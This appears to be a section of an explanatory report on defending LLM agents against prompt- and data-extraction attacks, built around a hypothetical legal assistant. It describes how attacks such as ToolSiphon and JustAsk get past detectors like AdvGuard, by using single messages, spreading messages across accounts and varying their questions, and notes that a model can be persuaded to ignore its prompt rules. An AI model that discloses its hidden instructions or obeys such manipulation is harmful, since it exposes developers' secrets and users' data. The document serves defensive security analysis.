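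AdvGuard's main weakness is that it doesn't analyse a group of messages until it contains 30. JustAsk usually needed only one message. Against attacks that short, only the rating of individual messages can help. That rating alone caught 69% of attack messages in one comparison and at least 95% in a test with other collections of attacks. An attacker can also spread messages over several accounts, which AdvGuard doesn't connect. Nayan and colleagues answer that spreading them makes an attack slower and more expensive, which is a fair point about attacks that need hundreds of messages but not about those that need only one.

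ToolSiphon needs hundreds of messages, so a detector of this kind would have time to act. But ToolSiphon's questions are about the subject of the data, such as court decisions, and each is designed to differ from the last. Nayan and colleagues trained AdvGuard to detect prompt extraction, and no one has tested it on attacks that copy data this way.

### Publishing less about the tools

A developer can also try to withhold documentation from the attacker. The best evidence on this comes from Zang and colleagues' ToolSiphon tests, in which hiding the descriptions of an agent's other tools protected only about 8% of the data. Hiding the target tool's purpose might protect more, but a company can't easily sell a service without telling customers what it does.

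Customers also need some of the details that help attackers. Our case-search tool leaves out unpublished decisions. A lawyer who doesn't know this may find nothing and wrongly tell a client that no court has considered the question. An auditor checking whether the assistant treats users fairly would want to know its rules about when to search and when to refuse. ToolSiphon benefits most from details that distinguish one tool from another, and customers need those same details to choose the right product.

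The developer can shorten the public page without changing the description the model receives. Shortening the model's description too would be riskier, because the agent relies on it to choose tools. On a public Model Context Protocol server, outsiders and agents may read the same description, so the developer can't hide it from outsiders without also hiding it from agents.

Defences that target the copying seem to offer more protection. Adding a defence to the system prompt reportedly lowered ToolSiphon's coverage of the health data from 82% to 58%, a larger drop than hiding the other tools' descriptions caused on average. But Zang and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective against the defences they tested. A limit on how many records one account can retrieve would restrict the attacker whatever wording they used, though it would also restrict customers who do a lot of research.

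### Whether hidden prompts should be secrets

All of these defences assume that the hidden text is worth protecting, and many developers regard it as property. Jawad and Brunel argue that the system prompt is what distinguishes many commercial products from the general model underneath. A competitor who obtains it gets the benefit of weeks of testing and revision for almost nothing. The argument is even stronger for skills, which people sell as separate products. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies that run agent platforms should make protecting skills a basic design requirement.

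Security is another argument for secrecy. Sahu and colleagues note that system prompts may contain passwords for other services, internal policies and hidden tokens for detecting attacks. Tests by Li and colleagues suggest that a recovered prompt can help with a later attack even if it contains no such secrets.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. Its list for LLM applications does include system prompt leakage, as entry LLM07:2025, and Sahu and colleagues cite the entry as recognition of how serious leakage is. But OWASP believes the real danger is what developers put in the prompt and what they expect it to enforce.

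Suppose our legal assistant's prompt contained the password for the court database. A developer could add a ban, a shield and two filters, and an attacker with enough attempts might still get the password. If the developer moves the password into the code that runs the search, the model never receives it and can't disclose it. If only partners may see certain files, the code should also check who is asking, because a user might persuade the model to ignore a rule in the prompt without ever seeing that rule. Moving passwords and permission checks into code doesn't make the assistant worse for ordinary users, and it is the only defence here that repeated attempts can't weaken.

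This defence doesn't protect the instructions themselves, because the model has to read them. A developer who considers them valuable still has reason to use the other defences, but should expect them to delay copying rather than prevent it. Zheng and colleagues say current technology can't keep prompts secret, but their mostly generic extractions can't establish that.

Some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, have published system prompts, and anyone can read those in the open-source Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. If a published prompt is complete and current, users and auditors can trust it more than an extracted one. These companies have less to lose by publishing than the maker of our legal assistant does. A competitor who copies the legal assistant's prompt can rent the same model and may then have most of the product, whereas copying Claude's prompt doesn't give a competitor Claude itself.
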